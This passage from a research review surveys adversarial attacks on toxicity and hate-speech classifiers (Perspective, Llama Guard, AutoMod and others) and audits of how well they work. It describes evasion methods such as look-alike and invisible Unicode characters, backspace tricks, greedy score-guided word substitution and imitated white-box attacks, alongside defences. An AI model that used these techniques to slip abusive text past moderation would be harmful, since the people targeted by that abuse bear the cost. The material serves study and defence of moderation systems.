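Kahu and Ahuja (2025) published a follow-up with a similar title, *All You Need is "Leet"*. Its web references date from 2019, so it probably tested Perspective as it was then. They used 20,705 tweets from a collection of hate speech and found the most toxic words in each tweet by deleting one word at a time and noting how far Perspective's score fell. By "leet" they mean letters from other alphabets that resemble English ones, so they did not test replacing letters with numbers. They counted a tweet as toxic if it scored above 0.66 and reported the percentage of all tweets that went from toxic to non-toxic. The table omits their tests with invisible characters.

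| Change | Tweets that moved to a lower category | Same, plus tweets that received no score |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Underscores for spaces | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| Underscores and look-alike letters | 79.8% | 86.8% |

Kahu and Ahuja claim that their best attack evades detection for 86.8 per cent of hateful text. Seven percentage points of that figure come from tweets that Perspective could not score because it did not recognise the language. Those tweets get through only if the site publishes unscored comments. Among tweets that did receive a score, combining look-alike letters with underscores raised the evasion rate by only about one point over underscores alone. The study therefore mainly contributes a test on thousands of tweets showing that Perspective was still vulnerable to changes in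 word boundaries, a weakness that earlier work had tested on only nine comments. The evidence that altered text keeps its meaning is thin, since Kahu and Ahuja showed some altered sentences to their classmates, who agreed that all of them were still hateful.

Röttger and colleagues checked meaning more carefully. Five trained annotators labelled each of their short test sentences, and the team removed any sentence for which fewer than four chose the intended label. Most alterations affect a single word, as in "I haet", so they are milder than those in the 2018 study. In December 2020 Perspective caught over 98 per cent of the most explicit unaltered hate. It caught 88.7 per cent of hateful sentences with swapped letters, 80.1 per cent of those with a missing space, 74.0 per cent of those with spaces inside a word and 68.2 per cent of those with numbers for letters. The team used a threshold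 of 0.5, and a site with a higher threshold would have missed more.

The same tests included two classifiers built on BERT, a language model that splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces in its vocabulary. They did worse than Perspective, catching 48.0 and 43.9 per cent of the sentences in which numbers replaced letters. Splitting a word keeps some information about its spelling, but the pieces of a disguised insult may not be associated with abuse.

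In the bachelor's thesis *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, Wunderlin (2022) repeated most of the 2018 changes on 2,550 German texts. Perspective's F1 score for detecting attacks on identity was 0.344 on unaltered text, 0.241 with swapped letters, 0.165 without spaces and 0.0 with numbers in place of letters. She altered ordinary texts as well as hateful ones, so some of these falls reflect new false positives.

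Without spaces, more than 1,500 of her texts received exactly the same score, 0.702. This was above her threshold of 0.65, so deleting the spaces had made Perspective flag many texts it could not parse. Adding "Liebe", the German for "love", lowered the score for these texts to 0.071. Many texts with numbers for letters also received exactly 0.071, and she suspects that it is a default. The English toxicity score had become more resistant by then. Deleting the spaces and adding "love" brought only one of the nine comments from 2017 below 0.40, although all nine still scored below 0.7.

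Automatic changes usually affect every word they can, whereas a person is more likely to disguise only the insult. Wunderlin replaced letters with numbers to varying degrees in one German text, which scored 0.95 unaltered. The score was 0.97 after she changed one letter in each of two key words, 0.61 after she changed more letters in the key words, and 0.33 after she altered nearly every word. This is only one example, but it suggests that results for fully altered texts may exaggerate how well a lightly disguised insult would evade a classifier.

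Large language models are harder to evade with these alterations. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied similar tests in several languages. ChatGPT caught between 92.5 and 100 per cent of hateful sentences in which numbers replaced letters, and between 83.5 and 99.4 per cent of those with missing spaces. But it also wrongly flagged most sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, classifying at most 41 per cent of them correctly in any language. Some of its success with altered spellings may therefore come from a general tendency to flag text as hateful.

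## Automated search for text that passes

The programs that Gröndahl and colleagues wrote in 2018 altered every text in the same way, regardless of the effect on the score. A search program instead makes a change, keeps it if the score falls, and then tries another, much as the Washington team had done by hand on Jigsaw's page. It stops when the text passes or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of changed words.

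### How a search proceeds

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) divides such an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of permitted changes, a method for choosing the next change, and limits meant to preserve the meaning. The paper's attack, ToxicTrap, developed at Amazon Web Services, first finds the words that most affect the score.

For example, the toy classifier from the previous section gave "you are an idiot" a score of 0.90, and the site flags anything above 0.8. The program deletes one word at a time. The score stays at 0.90 without "are" or "an", but falls to 0.88 without "you" and to 0.31 without "idiot". The program therefore restores the sentence and tries replacements for "idiot". If "fool" has a weight of +2.6, the score is 0.86 and the site still flags the comment. If "dunce" is outside the vocabulary, its weight is 0, so the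 score drops to 0.31 and the search ends after seven queries.

This kind of search is called greedy because it settles on one word at a time and never goes back. A beam search develops several partly altered versions at once, which takes far more queries. Against one of the classifiers that Bespalov and colleagues built, the greedy search succeeded on 98.75 per cent of texts with about 49 queries each, and the beam search on 99.54 per cent with 756. The beam search helped more against a classifier trained on tweets, where success rose from 72 to 90 per cent while queries rose from 48 to 442. At Perspective's 2025 limit of one query per second, 49 queries would take less than a minute and 756 about thirteen minutes.

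### What a score gives an attacker

A search program can measure partial progress if the classifier returns a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a comment contains two insults, each with a weight of +3.0 in the toy classifier. Removing either one lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90, which shows that both words matter. If the classifier returns only "flagged", removing any single word gives the same result, so the program has to find the right pair of changes by luck.

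In practice, the advantage of seeing scores can be small. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) ran the same search with and without scores on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With up to five changes allowed, the search succeeded up to 80.0 per cent of the time with the model's probabilities and 79.6 per cent with only the chosen label. The search often succeeded with a single change, which may be why measuring partial progress helped so little. They did not repeat the comparison on a toxicity classifier.

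An attacker can also use scores to build a copy of the classifier. Alexiou and Mertoguno describe a project that sent unlabelled texts to Perspective, trained a neural network on the returned scores, and then attacked the network. The attacker has white-box access to the copy, and attacks built on it may transfer to Perspective.

### Imitating a white-box attack

An attacker can also do without the scores. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Alphabet had released, and attacked it with an existing white-box method called HotFlip. HotFlip replaces single characters. It uses the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. To estimate the effect of replacing character a at position i with character b, it computes

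estimated increase in loss = ∂L/∂x(i, b) − ∂L/∂x(i, a)

where x(i, b) is the input that represents character b at position i. One gradient computation yields this estimate for every possible replacement in the sentence, and HotFlip picks the largest. It is still slow, because it explores several sequences of replacements and starts from nothing with each new sentence.

Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each replacement it made. They then trained a second network to predict, from the sentence alone, which character HotFlip would replace and with what. This network ran 19 to 39 times faster than two standard versions of HotFlip and needed only slightly more replacements, about 5.1 per comment compared with 4.5 for HotFlip and 56 when characters were replaced at random.

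To test Perspective, they altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier rated each one below 0.5, then submitted them to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42 per cent of the comments fell below the 0.7 threshold for "toxic". The paper counts these as misclassified, although some scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which it calls "uncertain". Hosseini and colleagues had suggested blocking users after several failed attempts, but this would not have interrupted the search, because it ran entirely on the team's own classifier.

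The human check was better than most. Five annotators judged 150 sentences, a mix of toxic, non-toxic and altered, and nobody saw both versions of the same sentence. They rated 89.8 per cent of the unaltered toxic sentences as toxic and 87.6 per cent of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a different version of the imitation network than the one used against Perspective. That version made more replacements on average (8.6 per comment), so its sentences were probably harder to read. The check did not establish that readers recovered every word. In one printed example, "to be driven away and die" became "to be driven away and dke" and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.32, but a reader without the original might not guess the last word.

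### Text that looks the same but is stored differently

Boucher and colleagues kept text readable by changing how it is stored without changing how it looks. A computer stores text as a series of numbers, each of which stands for a character in the Unicode standard. To display the text, software looks up a shape for each number in a font and follows control characters, which have no shape but can, for instance, make text run from right to left. A classifier works directly on the stored numbers. Different series can look the same on screen, so a reader sees a familiar insult where tokenisation produces fragments or unknown units.

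The paper names four classes of change:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but can split a word in two for the model.
- Homoglyphs are characters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".
- Reorderings store the letters in one order and use control characters to display them in another.
- Deletions add letters followed by a backspace, so that the display removes them but the model still reads them.

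In one example, a program lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent by adding five letters and five backspaces. It found such changes by keeping 32 candidate alterations and recombining the best over at most ten rounds.

The team tested two toxicity classifiers with up to five changes per sentence. They ran 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions through an open-source model from IBM, and homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut its performance by up to 75 per cent. Invisible characters had no effect, most likely because the model's tokeniser discards them. The team tested the second classifier, Perspective, on only 50 sentences and published the results as a graph without stating the rates. They report that every system they tested, in toxicity detection and other tasks, was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes of change.

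These changes can help someone on a real site only if they reach the classifier intact. Most software does not copy deleted letters to the clipboard, so an attacker would usually have to send a deletion directly to the model instead of pasting it into a comment box. According to the team's website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, deletions also display correctly only in some settings. Invisible characters and homoglyphs are transmitted more reliably. In tests of spam filters for text messages, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both survived delivery and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones.

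Boucher and colleagues proposed that developers clean the input before a model processes it. A program can strip out invisible characters, carry out any deletions, and put the letters in the order a screen would show them. Homoglyphs are harder to handle because the program needs a table that maps each unusual character to its common counterpart, and Unicode had 143,859 characters at the time, many of which people use legitimately in other languages.

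A more general remedy is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives roughly what a person sees. When the team tried this on a translation model, it stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs, but recognition errors lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2 per cent. The team did not measure how it would affect a toxicity classifier's accuracy.

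### ToxicTrap

ToxicTrap again used visible changes, combining misspellings, look-alike letters and synonyms. It also introduced a search goal for multilabel classifiers, which can give one comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". A comment with a low insult score is still flagged if the classifier labels it a threat, so the search has to bring the score for every harmful label below its threshold and raise the score for the "benign" label above its own.

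Bespalov and colleagues trained three classifiers on public data and tested their attack, ToxicTrap, only on toxic texts that each classifier had flagged correctly. It succeeded on 98.75 per cent of these texts against the multilabel classifier, 99.27 per cent against one that only separated toxic from benign comments, and 72.23 per cent against the one trained on tweets. The conditions favoured the attacker, because ToxicTrap could run as many queries as it needed against models on the team's own machines.

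The team then applied adversarial training and ran ToxicTrap against the retrained models. This is a stricter test than the one in the 2018 study, because the search could look for whatever weaknesses remained. The success rate against the multilabel classifier fell from 98.75 to 71.7 per cent, and the average number of queries rose from 49 to 91. The success rate against the tweet classifier fell much further, from 72 to 11 per cent. When the team trained the tweet classifier on five other attacks instead of ToxicTrap, ToxicTrap succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. That version also caught less ordinary abuse, with recall down from 0.71 to 0.64.

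### Later tests of the same attacks

Some of the same researchers soon questioned the quality of such attacks. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attack programs, including 20 variants of ToxicTrap, and collected 936,742 texts that had fooled a classifier. Human annotators reviewed samples of 200. They judged 88.5 per cent of the unfiltered texts toxic and 79.6 per cent natural enough to have been written by a person. In one failure, a program had turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots running Seattle" into praise for "capable geeks". The attack counted this as a success, although the classifier was right to pass the new text.

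Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates and any texts that had bad grammar or unnatural wording or no longer seemed toxic. This left 264,672 texts, or 28 per cent of the collection. About half of the collection consisted of duplicates, so the 72 per cent they removed were not all invalid. They then sent part of the filtered set to four moderation systems that the programs had never attacked, along with a smaller set of harmless texts that the programs had altered to cause false alarms.

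| System | Toxic texts passed (Wikipedia comments) | Toxic texts passed (tweets) | Harmless texts flagged (Wikipedia comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open-source classifier | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, a version since replaced | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% |

The attacks transferred to all four systems, but far less reliably than they had worked on their original targets, except against Llama Guard. Each figure also includes some texts that the system would have missed even without the alterations. The last column changes the ranking, because NeMo Guardrails passed the fewest toxic texts but flagged most of the harmless ones, and Llama Guard did the reverse. Some of the apparent robustness therefore reflects how readily each system flags any text, toxic or not.

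Retraining had a similar side effect. Adding filtered attacks to Detoxify's training data reduced the share of toxic texts it let through from 54 to 23 per cent, but raised the share of altered harmless texts it flagged from 2 to 23 per cent. Training on a balanced mixture of toxic and harmless examples brought false alarms back down to 4 per cent and kept almost all of the improvement in catching toxic texts. Filtering the toxic examples for quality made little difference, so even flawed attacks were useful for training.

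Classifiers newer than those ToxicTrap was built to test are still vulnerable. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report that altered text can still reduce leading toxicity classifiers to near-zero accuracy. They traced much of the problem to individual attention heads, the components that control how words in a text influence one another. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered text by up to 70.4 percentage points in one classifier and 37.3 in Llama Guard 2, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 0.6 points.

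### Similarity scores in place of readers

A program that tries dozens of versions of each text cannot ask a person about every one, so it uses a measure of similarity instead. Another model turns the original and the altered sentence into embeddings, u and v, and the program compares their directions:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and the program rejects any version that scores below a set limit. This score can miss important changes in meaning. Changing one word in a long sentence barely changes the embedding, even if that word carried the insult. Words with opposite meanings also tend to occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can lie close together.

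Bespalov and colleagues relied on such a limit and reported no check by human readers. In some of the successful attacks they printed, the program had replaced a slur with "wolf" or "fatigue". They noticed that synonyms from one source often removed the abuse, and recommended another source. Some of the original labels were also questionable. One tweet that the attack got past the classifier was a person's remark that the neighbours hated them for smoking weed and playing loud music, which arguably should have passed unaltered.

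*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how much the limit matters. The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the output of two synonym-based attacks on sentiment classifiers kept its meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". They then raised the limits until people generally agreed, which took a cosine similarity of 0.98 for sentences and 0.9 for single words, and added a grammar checker. The success rate of one attack fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent, depending on the data. ToxicTrap's limit of 0.84 is based on the angle between the embeddings and corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. This looks lenient, although scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable.

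Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, put the same question to 378 people, using reviews of films and services altered by nine attacks. Participants disagreed with the original label for 28 per cent of the altered texts and 11 per cent of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Readers' answers were little better than guesses for two of the attacks, while four others made no significant difference.

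The inflation in toxicity studies is probably smaller. The 88.5 per cent that annotators judged toxic in *TaeBench* is close to the 89.8 per cent that Gil and colleagues found for unaltered comments, though the two teams used different instructions. Many of these attacks only misspell words, which readers can usually still recognise, and an abusive comment often contains more than one abusive word. But checking that a comment is still toxic is a looser test than checking that it keeps its meaning, since a threat that has become a mild insult would pass.

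Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people recognised 60 per cent of the altered texts as the work of a computer, and argue that such texts pose no real threat. Their argument is reasonable for fake reviews or phishing, which fail if the reader becomes suspicious. It applies less to abuse, because an insult can hurt its target even if the wording looks strange. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) accordingly starts from human perception and looks for signals that stay obvious to readers but are poorly captured by automated moderators.

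## Audits of commercial services on unaltered speech

The experiments described so far mostly took abuse that a classifier recognised and altered it until it passed, but much hateful text passes unaltered. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues sent five commercial services large collections of hateful and harmless texts without changing them. On one collection, Perspective passed three-quarters of the hateful texts, most of which contain no slur or swear word.

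### Hate speech without slurs

That collection is ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built to study implicit hate speech. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them hateful and half harmless. One hateful statement claims that members of a group "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment". The insult lies entirely in the idea, since none of the words is abusive and some are complimentary.

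The team showed examples of such statements to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which wrote similar ones. About 98 per cent of the generated statements contain no slurs or profanity. Annotators who reviewed a sample agreed that 94.5 per cent of the hateful statements were hate speech.

A program called ALICE wrote about 5 per cent of the statements, and its purpose was to fool a classifier. At each step it ranked the possible next words by

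0.5 × log P(word | text so far) + 0.5 × log P(harmless | text including the word)

ALICE uses a probability from the language model to keep the sentence fluent and one from the classifier under attack to steer a hateful sentence towards wording that the classifier accepts. It is therefore an automated search like those in the previous section, except that it writes new text instead of altering existing text. GPT-3 generated the other 95 per cent of ToxiGen without a classifier.

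### Error rates of five services

Hartmann and colleagues used 7,800 ToxiGen statements and three collections of human writing: 50,000 fairly long comments from Civil Comments, 14,000 short posts from HateXplain, and 33,000 social media posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The abuse in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while many SBIC posts rely on stereotypes. The researchers balanced each collection between hateful and harmless texts. They ran the tests in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results.

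| Service | ToxiGen, false negatives | ToxiGen, false positives | Civil Comments, false negatives | Civil Comments, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (probably about 54%) | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |

The false negative rate the audit reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. In a balanced dataset, accuracy equals one minus the average of the two error rates. OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70.3 per cent and false positive rate of 5.6 per cent therefore imply a false negative rate of about 54 per cent. The error rates in the other four rows are consistent with their reported accuracies. If the higher figure is right, OpenAI's service missed about as much of ToxiGen as Amazon's did.

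Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in ToxiGen than in Civil Comments. Perspective's miss rate was more than three times as high on ToxiGen. Google's service missed the fewest hateful comments in Civil Comments, but it also flagged 58.4 per cent of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

ToxiGen's statements are artificial, so the results on SBIC are an important check. Perspective missed 55 per cent of the hateful posts in SBIC, OpenAI missed 53.4 per cent and Amazon missed 25.1 per cent. These services also often miss implicit hate written by people, though some miss less of it than their ToxiGen results would suggest.

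Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well it works, because Jigsaw published that collection. The audit also reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC was 97.2 per cent on Civil Comments, close to the figures in Jigsaw's documentation, but only 82.9 per cent on ToxiGen, 73.9 per cent on SBIC and 70.2 per cent on HateXplain.

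An AUC of 82.9 per cent is still much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Perspective usually scored hateful ToxiGen statements above harmless ones, but it scored most of the hateful ones below the threshold. A site could catch more of them by lowering its threshold, at the cost of more false positives. Many sites and researchers raise it instead. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a comparison of classifiers on German newspaper comments, cites a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 for research with Perspective. A lower threshold would help less with Google's service, whose AUC on ToxiGen was only 65 per cent.

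Some of the apparent misses are disputable. Two members of the audit team read a sample of false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain and judged between 7 and 12 per cent of them, depending on the service, not to be hateful. They were unsure about the cause or the label of another 12 to 18 per cent. However, the main tests on ToxiGen and Civil Comments used only texts whose annotators had all agreed, which removed many borderline cases that a real site would have to decide.

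### Words that raise and lower the score

Hartmann and colleagues suspected that the services relied on words that name groups. To test this, they replaced the name of a majority group in a sentence with that of a minority and calculated

difference = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

The audit used 34 pairs of minority and majority terms in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on all five services. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", where a negative difference means that the minority term raised the score. If a harmless sentence scored 0.60 with the majority term, a rise of 0.24 would take it over a threshold of 0.8.

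The effect was stronger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score towards its maximum. It probably comes from the training data. In HateXplain, for example, 85 per cent of the sentences containing these neutral terms for minorities were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the name of the group as evidence of hate. Terms for Latino people, by contrast, often lowered scores slightly. The team suggests that the training data contained too few examples of hate against Latino people, which would also make classifiers more likely to miss it.

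Perspective already had this weakness in August 2017, when it gave "I am a man" a score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Jigsaw published its own findings on the problem in 2018 and later ran a public competition to reduce it. By 2024 Perspective flagged far fewer neutral statements about minorities than most of its competitors did.

To find out which other words mattered, the team used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words of a text. It hides different combinations of words behind a placeholder, sends each version to the service and records how the score changes when a given word reappears. For a text of n words, the contribution of word i is

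Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S is any set of the other words and f(S) is the score when only those words are visible. The fraction weights the sets so that the result is an average over every order in which the words could appear.

Suppose a text has only two words that matter, "gay" and "lucky", and the service returns these scores:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
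| neither | 0.10 |
| "gay" | 0.60 |
| "lucky" | 0.05 |
| both | 0.45 |

Revealing "gay" adds 0.50 to the score if "lucky" is hidden and 0.40 if "lucky" is visible, so the contribution of "gay" is the average, +0.45. Revealing "lucky" lowers the score by 0.05 if "gay" is hidden and 0.15 if "gay" is visible, so its contribution is −0.10. The two contributions add up to 0.35, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

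A text of 20 words has more than a million possible combinations of words, so in practice software estimates each word's contribution from a sample of them. To limit the number of queries, Hartmann and colleagues analysed only misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, but they still needed over a million.

Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among those that most raised the scores of harmless texts that the services flagged. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 were names of groups of people. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave", "health" and "protect" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed. Gröndahl and colleagues had achieved the same effect in 2018 by adding unrelated words to hateful tweets, whereas the pleasant words in these texts were already part of the insult.

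The team left out correctly classified texts, so these lists describe the services' errors, not how the services handle each word in general. Some listed words, such as "steel" and "chapter", have no obvious connection to hate or kindness, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

The two team members who read the sample also assigned a cause to each error. They attributed 19 to 28 per cent of the missed texts to implicit hate, 8 to 15 per cent to an unfamiliar name for the target group, and 4 to 9 per cent to positive words. Misspellings accounted for at most 3 per cent on any service, so a service could handle every misspelling perfectly and still miss most of these texts. The services may still be vulnerable to respelling, because a language model wrote ToxiGen and the dataset probably contains few misspellings.

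### HateCheck and its contrasting pairs

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2020, uses sentences that look alike but differ in meaning to test whether a classifier takes the whole sentence into account. The contribution assigned to a single word can't show this. HateCheck borrows functional testing from software engineering, where a tester checks one ability of a program at a time by comparing its output with the correct answer.

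The team chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems caught people for quoting abuse to criticise it. The finished set has 29 tests and 3,728 short English sentences. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelt abuse, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Many sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name, so the same wording appears for women, Muslims, disabled people and four other groups.

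The table pairs tests from the two sets. It shows the share of sentences that Perspective classified correctly in December 2020, using its identity-attack score and a threshold of 0.5.

| Hateful sentences | Correct | Similar but harmless sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | 100.0% | Profanity without hate | 98.0% |
| Hate with a slur | 66.0% | Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |
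| A negated positive statement ("lives do not matter") | 96.4% | A negated hateful statement ("No … deserves to die") | 3.8% |
| Strong dislike of a group | 98.6% | Praise of a group | 54.0% |
| Calling a group vile or disgusting | 95.7% | Telling someone to stop saying so | 18.4% |

Perspective distinguished hateful swearing from ordinary swearing almost perfectly, so it did not simply flag every rude word. It did much worse with negation. It flagged 96.4 per cent of the sentences that used negation to express hate (third row), but it also flagged 128 of the 133 sentences in which negation made a hateful statement harmless. Flagging any sentence that mentions a group alongside death or worthlessness would produce both results. Testing only the hateful sentences would have hidden this problem, which Hosseini and colleagues noticed in 2017.

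Perspective did much better on the spelling variants, catching 68 to 89 per cent of them. Jigsaw later replaced the underlying model. According to *Digital Guardians*, the new one learns for itself how to group single characters into word fragments. This should help it catch misspelt words, but not insults that contain no abusive words.

Perspective caught 85 per cent of the implicit insults in HateCheck, a far higher share than it caught in ToxiGen. The HateCheck insults are short and blunt, such as a claim that a group belongs "in a zoo", and each names its target. Text labelled "implicit" therefore varies widely in how hard it is to detect, and a result on one collection may not hold for another.

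Another commercial classifier, Two Hat's SiftNinja, caught only 9 per cent of HateCheck's hateful sentences. It classified 96.2 per cent of negated hate correctly because it flagged so few sentences of any kind. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the method in ten languages. It tests hate that contains slurs, but leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with innocent second meanings because these have no direct equivalents in most of the languages.

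### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

People answering abuse often need the same words that raise a toxicity score, because counter-speech, which challenges a hateful statement, tends to repeat part of it. Philosophers distinguish mentioning words in this way from using them. Perspective misclassified more than 80 per cent of HateCheck's counter-speech sentences, where the hateful words were mentioned rather than used.

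Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found a lower rate of false flags in experts' replies to hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 per cent of the replies and missed 37 per cent of the hateful statements. Its score for attacks on identity did about the same. GPT-4 flagged 9 per cent of the replies and missed 20 per cent of the hateful statements. The sample was small, so these figures have margins of error of five to nine percentage points. Experts also tend to dispute the claim behind an insult, often repeating only a few of its words, whereas HateCheck's sentences repeat its harshest part. A commenter who quotes an insult in full is probably more likely to be flagged than these results suggest.

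Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection. HateCheck covers five, and Perspective wrongly flagged every reclaimed use of three of them. In the 2024 audit, the readers attributed up to 10 per cent of a service's false positives to reclaimed language and another 6 to 9 per cent to counter-speech.

Because of these errors, the classifiers may pass a politely worded insult to a group but flag a reply in which a member of that group quotes an old slur.

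### An audit inside a live platform

Hosted services return scores, which a site must still turn into decisions. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, recorded the decisions of AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. They opened channels that nobody else could see, where one bot posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back. For the main test they sent over 107,000 messages from four datasets, including ToxiGen and SBIC, with the relevant filters at their strictest setting.

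AutoMod stopped 22 per cent of the hateful messages, but only 7 per cent of those from ToxiGen and 6 per cent of those from a collection of implicit hate on Twitter. Even among SBIC posts that every annotator considered offensive, it stopped only 19 per cent. About 90 per cent of the messages it missed contained no profanity.

The team then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced each neutral name for a group with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110. Because the team used only messages that AutoMod had missed, the jump from 0 to 100 per cent overstates the average effect of a slur. Still, a slur was enough to get these messages blocked, although they were already offensive without one.

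AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive terms. The team had a language model write educational or empowering sentences using 20 such terms, and AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise banned terms if the intent is clearly friendly or empowering. Streamers can permit particular terms, but AutoMod would then also allow those terms in abusive messages.

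### Missing context and truncated text

Whether a sentence is hateful often depends on what came before it. "Send them home" is kind under an article about exhausted nurses and hostile under one about refugees. Perspective gives the sentence the same score both times because it receives only the text. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues lists the missing information as who is speaking, who the target is, how they know each other, and the rest of the conversation. This gap leads to missed hate speech, as when "them" means refugees, and to false flags, as when the person using a slur belongs to the group it refers to.

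AutoMod apparently judges each message separately, although a classifier built into a platform could use the surrounding conversation. When Shukla and colleagues posted only 100 hateful messages, AutoMod blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages and when they changed the order. The added messages were unrelated, so the test does not show how much a real conversation would have helped AutoMod.

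Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, or roughly 85 words of English, according to the review, which cites Talas and Hutchings (2023). Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention this limit. Comments in the Civil Comments collection average 48 words, so most would fit. In a longer comment, an insult past the limit would not affect the score, however plainly it was worded. Researchers who scored long posts without knowing about the limit measured only the beginning of each post.

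Most audits also lack context, because they use isolated texts that annotators judged without seeing the surrounding conversation. They can count sentences that are hateful on any reading, but not those that are hateful only in a particular thread. Their false negative rates therefore omit some abuse that people on a real site would recognise.

### Silent retraining

An audit describes a service as it was on the test dates. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users keep an older version. It announced changes in an online group, but said the announcements could not cover every update.

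In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its makers had split each sentence in two and used Perspective to score the first half, called the prompt, before September 2020. Researchers give these prompts to language models to see whether the models continue them with abuse. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023 and reported that the number above 0.5 had fallen by 49 per cent, but their counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give a fall of 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

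The text had not changed, so the whole difference came from the classifier. This doesn't show which version was better. Some of the 10,000 prompts may have been false positives that Jigsaw had corrected, and others may have become new false negatives. A site that had kept its threshold at 0.5 would have flagged half as many such texts after the update, possibly without anyone on the staff knowing why.

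HELM, a public comparison of language models, used Perspective to measure how often each of 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output, 24 positions in the ranking changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Models added early had been at a disadvantage because an older, stricter version of Perspective had scored them.

The 2026 review shows how many studies this could affect. Of the 241 papers it covers, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter their training data, and 18 were critiques. The review points out that evaluation was circular when developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to judge whether the model was toxic, because the test could not reveal the filter's errors. Perspective closes at the end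 of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the original measurements.

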